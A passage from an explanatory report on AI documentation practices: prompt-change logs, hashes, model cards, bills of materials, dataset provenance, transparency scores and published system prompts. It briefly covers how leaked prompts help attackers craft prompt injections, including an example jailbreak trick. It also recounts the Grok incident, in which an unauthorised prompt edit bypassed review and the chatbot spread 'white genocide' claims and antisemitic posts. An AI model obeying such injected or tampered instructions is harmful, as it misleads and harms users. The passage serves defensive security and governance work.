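Neither method helps the users of a hosted model. They send text to the provider's servers and receive text back, so they never have a file to hash. Even if the provider published a hash, users could not check that its servers were running the matching file. This is why Sotiropoulos marks hashes as "not applicable" for the chatbot app and has the LLM platform keep them mainly for internal use. The provider's staff, or an investigator with access to the servers, can still use hashes to check that the running model is the one the provider approved.

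### Using a prompt log

Sotiropoulos recommends that each entry in the log of prompt changes include the date, the user ID of the person who made the change and a description of it. Here is an invented entry for a local council's chatbot that answers questions about planning permission:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 12 May 2026, 14:32 |
| User ID | k.osei |
| Description | Shortened answers. Removed the instruction to refer questions about listed buildings to a planning officer. |

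On 14 May, a resident complains that the chatbot said she could replace the windows of her listed building (one legally protected for its historic interest) without consent. The developer searches saved conversations and finds that the chatbot referred such questions to an officer until the afternoon of 12 May, then began to answer them itself. The log shows one change at that time. The developer restores the old prompt in a test copy, asks the same questions several times with each version, and confirms that the edit caused the problem. The user ID shows who made the edit, so the developer can ask that person why.

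If the description had been "minor wording changes", the entry would have given little beyond the time. The guide's suggested fields omit the old and new text of the prompt, which is the most useful thing to keep. Ordinary version control software saves both automatically. The log should also show when a change went live, which may be days after the edit.

Sotiropoulos also recommends alerts. The chatbot's developer would have administrators alerted whenever someone edits a prompt that implements guardrails, and the fraud detection company would get an alert when weights change outside the normal release process. In the council's case, an alert could have led an administrator to question the edit on 12 May, before any resident complained.

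A chatbot's behaviour can change even when its prompts don't. The council's chatbot runs on another company's LLM, and if that company updates the model behind the same connection, the council's prompt log will have no record of the change. Elsewhere in the guide, Sotiropoulos suggests that operators give users at least a month's notice of model updates. A developer who receives these notices should keep them with the prompt log.

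### Whether disclosed prompts help attackers

The Code lets developers decide whether to share the log, but Sotiropoulos advises giving System Operators and Data Custodians access. The objection to sharing it is that an attacker can learn how the product works from a system prompt.

A leaked system prompt can help an attacker. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from a list of security risks by the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who reads the prompt knows which limit to try to get around. OWASP expanded the entry in its 2026 list to cover other hidden material, such as descriptions of the tools a model can use. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry treats exposure as something that makes other attacks worse. For example, an attacker who knows a chatbot's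 rules can write more targeted prompt injections (inputs designed to override its instructions).

OWASP nevertheless concludes that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Attackers can work out many of the rules without seeing the wording, by sending messages and watching the replies. Passwords and access keys should never be in the prompt, and software outside the model should enforce the bank's limit. OWASP keeps this position in the 2026 edition. It advises developers to assume attackers can discover hidden instructions, according to SC World's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP.

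This is a good reason not to worry much about a leaked prompt, but a weaker reason to publish the log, which can reveal more than the current prompt does. Attackers who read an entry such as "blocked the trick of asking for account details in the form of a poem" learn what to try on similar products that lack the fix.

The objection is a weak argument against keeping a log, because the Code lets developers keep it private. They still need to control who can read the log and deal with the old mistakes it preserves. If someone once put a password in the prompt, deleting it from the current version leaves a copy in the log, so the developer also has to change the password.

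## What developers documented in 2025 and 2026

The Code lets developers keep most of these records private, so outsiders cannot count how many audit trails or prompt logs exist. Researchers have instead counted what developers publish, mostly on Hugging Face. These counts measure public disclosure, not compliance with the Code, and many uploaders are outside its scope.

An operator who downloads a model from a stranger has no contract that lets them request internal records, so the model's public page may be the only documentation available when something goes wrong.

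### Model cards

González, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* that 68.5% of the 1,533,973 models on Hugging Face had a model card in March 2025, up from the 43% that Liang and colleagues found in October 2022. The share had not risen further by September 2026, when the site had about twice as many models and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found cards for 66.4% of them.

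Many model cards are copies. González and colleagues found that only 52% of models whose pages mentioned software engineering tasks had distinct documentation. One card had 715 near-duplicates. Some of these models were variants of the same original, and others were plain re-uploads. A copied card describes how the original developer trained the model and may omit the uploader's later changes, which an investigator would most want to know about.

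Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found model cards for 498 of them (99.6%). They reported safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%), a licence for 425 (85.0%) and an acceptable use policy for 106 (21.2%). They also searched the documentation for terms from a US government list of AI risks, and found none related to information security for 212 models (42%).

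A keyword shows only that a document mentions a subject. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests performed or the failures observed. The Code recommends documenting potential failure modes, and an operator can learn very little about them from a general warning.

The cards also rarely explained how other models had influenced the one described. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers. If that other model turns out to have been compromised, an operator needs to know which products were trained using it. Chae and colleagues did not count how many cards disclosed this influence.

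Among the 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance documentation a model had. Earlier studies had found that popular models were better documented than models across the whole site, but all 500 of these models are popular. The developer made more difference. For example, cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

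*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards into 11 categories and judged whether each card covered a category in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, often superficially.

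They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A program that searches cards for one heading will therefore miss the same information under another. Most of the large studies from these two years relied on automated searches, so their lowest figures probably understate what developers wrote.

Reading cards by hand avoids this problem but limits the sample size. For *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej read ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were trending in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the model's training or evaluation. None explained how the developer protected the model from outside attackers or made it auditable. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these omissions are, but even the five praised cards had them.

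### Bills of materials generated from public pages

Few developers write an AI bill of materials by hand, but software can assemble one from a model's public page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and analysed the 97,940 files it produced. The results show how much information the tool could find:

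| Field | Share of generated files |
|---|---|
| Format, serial number and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description that is more than a placeholder | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The tool fills in the fields in the first row itself, so the 100% there doesn't measure what developers documented. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and about 20 of those points came from fields the tool filled in.

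The zeros are also not a credible measure of what developers wrote. About three-quarters of cards had a training section in 2022, and it is very unlikely that every developer has since deleted it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledged that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. An operator who relies on a generated file should therefore check the original page before concluding that something is missing.

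The dataset figure is more informative because Hugging Face has a machine-readable tag for datasets. Pepe and colleagues found that tag on 14% of models in February 2023. Some of the increase to 39% may be real, but Erfan and colleagues left out models with few downloads, which tend to have poorer documentation.

Developers can also fill in a field without providing the documents that should accompany it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 462 items that major organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had labelled with permissive open-source licences. Only 7 (1.5%) came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. Principle 8 requires neither, but the result suggests that large companies also neglect routine paperwork on public sites.

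### Sources of training data

Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, used automated techniques and a manual check of a sample to analyse 11,682 Hugging Face datasets that had a card, at least 500 downloads and no access restrictions. Although a dataset card is the obvious place to record where data came from, very few explained how the creators made the dataset or named its sources. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, citing her study, give the share that described their source data as 3.47%, or about 405 datasets.

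This is far below what Yang found for the 100 most popular datasets, 86% of which had every section that Hugging Face suggests. Part of the gap is due to the difference in samples. An automated search may also have missed sources that developers described under unusual headings. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most of these datasets would still lack a basic statement of origin.

Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026), in *The Operationalization Gap*, came closer to testing whether an outsider could trace a dataset. They audited 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and Zenodo, a repository for research data, to see whether each identified someone accountable for the dataset, stated its origin, and included links or identifiers that would let a reader trace it back. Descriptions with all three were exceptionally rare. Datasets that developers had used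 to train models on Hugging Face had better documentation, but few had all three.

None of these researchers counted the datasets that follow the Code's recommendation to record a URL and collection time for each page. Studies of cards could easily miss these records, because datasets built from Common Crawl can store the URL and date in the data files, beside each page's text. Finding out how common this is would require examining those files.

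### The largest developers

The companies behind the best-known AI products publish little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with the computing power used for training and how people use the models after release.

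Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how a company acquired it, 3 cover processing and 5 cover properties such as size and language. For each method of acquisition, one indicator covers the company's top five sources. A list of sources is much less detailed than a log of pages, so even IBM's score does not show that the company could trace an altered web page.

Developers that release their models' weights vary widely in how much else they disclose. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more widely used, averaged 30.

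The average score had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

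A company's score also depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. Besides sorting the 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models rate the public documentation of 50 models, and xAI scored about 80%, near the top. Their scheme gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks and only 15% to data. For a customer who wants to know about xAI's training data, its score of 14 in the Stanford index is more informative.

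Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain, the duty also applies to free open-source models. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires much less detail than the URL, date and time that the Code recommends recording for each scraped page. Providers describe their crawlers, give the months in which they collected data, and list the domains that supplied the most content (the top 10%, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer). In the earlier example of the altered router page, such a summary might reveal that a developer had scraped the electronics forum at some point between January and June, but it could not show whether the scraper visited before or during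 the attack in March. Unlike the Code's log, which is voluntary and usually private, the summary is compulsory and public.

Few developers on Hugging Face mention the EU's AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found relevant references in 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications. Most were short statements about who was responsible for compliance, with little about how they achieved it. A developer can publish a training summary without naming the Act, so these figures do not show how many developers have published one.

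### Hashes and signatures

Hashes are the only record that Principle 8 requires developers to give to anyone who receives their model components. A count of published hashes would therefore measure compliance better than any of the figures above, but none of these studies includes one. Erfan and colleagues did not measure hashes or signatures, and the marking scheme in *AI Transparency Atlas* gives no points for them.

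The rate may be high without any effort by developers, because Hugging Face computes a SHA-256 hash for each large file uploaded and displays it on the file's page. It is debatable whether this satisfies the Code, which requires the developer to release the hash.

Signatures take deliberate effort, so a count of them would be better evidence of developers' habits. Erfan and colleagues describe one tool for this, AIBoMGen, which creates a signed bill of materials with hashes during training, but they give no figures for its use.

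### Published system prompts

The Hugging Face studies did not count published system prompts either. The clearest examples come from two companies that run their own chatbots.

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. It lists them by model in its release notes and dates each version, so readers can see what changed. Sotiropoulos left the full text of prompts out of his suggested log entries. Anthropic publishes the text but does not name the person who made each change. In 2025 the published prompts omitted the instructions for tools such as web search, and they do not apply to products that other companies build on Claude.

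xAI started publishing prompts after an incident. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

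The company could give the time of the change, so it evidently had some record. Its control over who could edit the prompt failed. A log would not have stopped the edit, though an alert of the kind Sotiropoulos recommends might have reduced how long users saw the results.

GitHub dates every published change, but the date shows when xAI updated the public copy, which may not be when the change reached users. The public copy may also not show changes elsewhere in the system. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model that had brought back old instructions. The log recommended by the Code would cover an update like this because it includes other configuration as well as system prompts.

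### Uptake of the Code

There appears to be no official count of AI developers who follow the Code. The nearest figures come from a survey of 50 firms that sell AI security services, which a research company carried out for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 92% had heard of the Code and 48% said they knew it in detail. Before interviewers asked about the Code directly, half said they referred to it when creating or selling services. Only 16% said they referred to it when dealing with clients.

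These firms are unusually well informed. They sell services such as penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), so they have a commercial reason to follow government security guidance. The researchers contacted 127 firms, and those most interested in the subject may have been the most likely to reply. The survey does not show whether any of the firms' clients keep an audit trail.

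The firms also reported which of the Code's principles their services supported. Services most often covered managing threats and risks (a primary aim of a service at 78% of firms), testing (77%) and securing infrastructure (72%). The largest gap was in disposing of data and models, for which 27% of firms offered nothing. DSIT's commentary does not single out documentation as a strength or a gap.

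DSIT concluded that publicity, incentives or enforcement aimed at the technology's producers and their customers could improve uptake. When the researchers asked the security firms what would encourage them to offer more services, 71% cited more demand from clients and 51% cited legislation.
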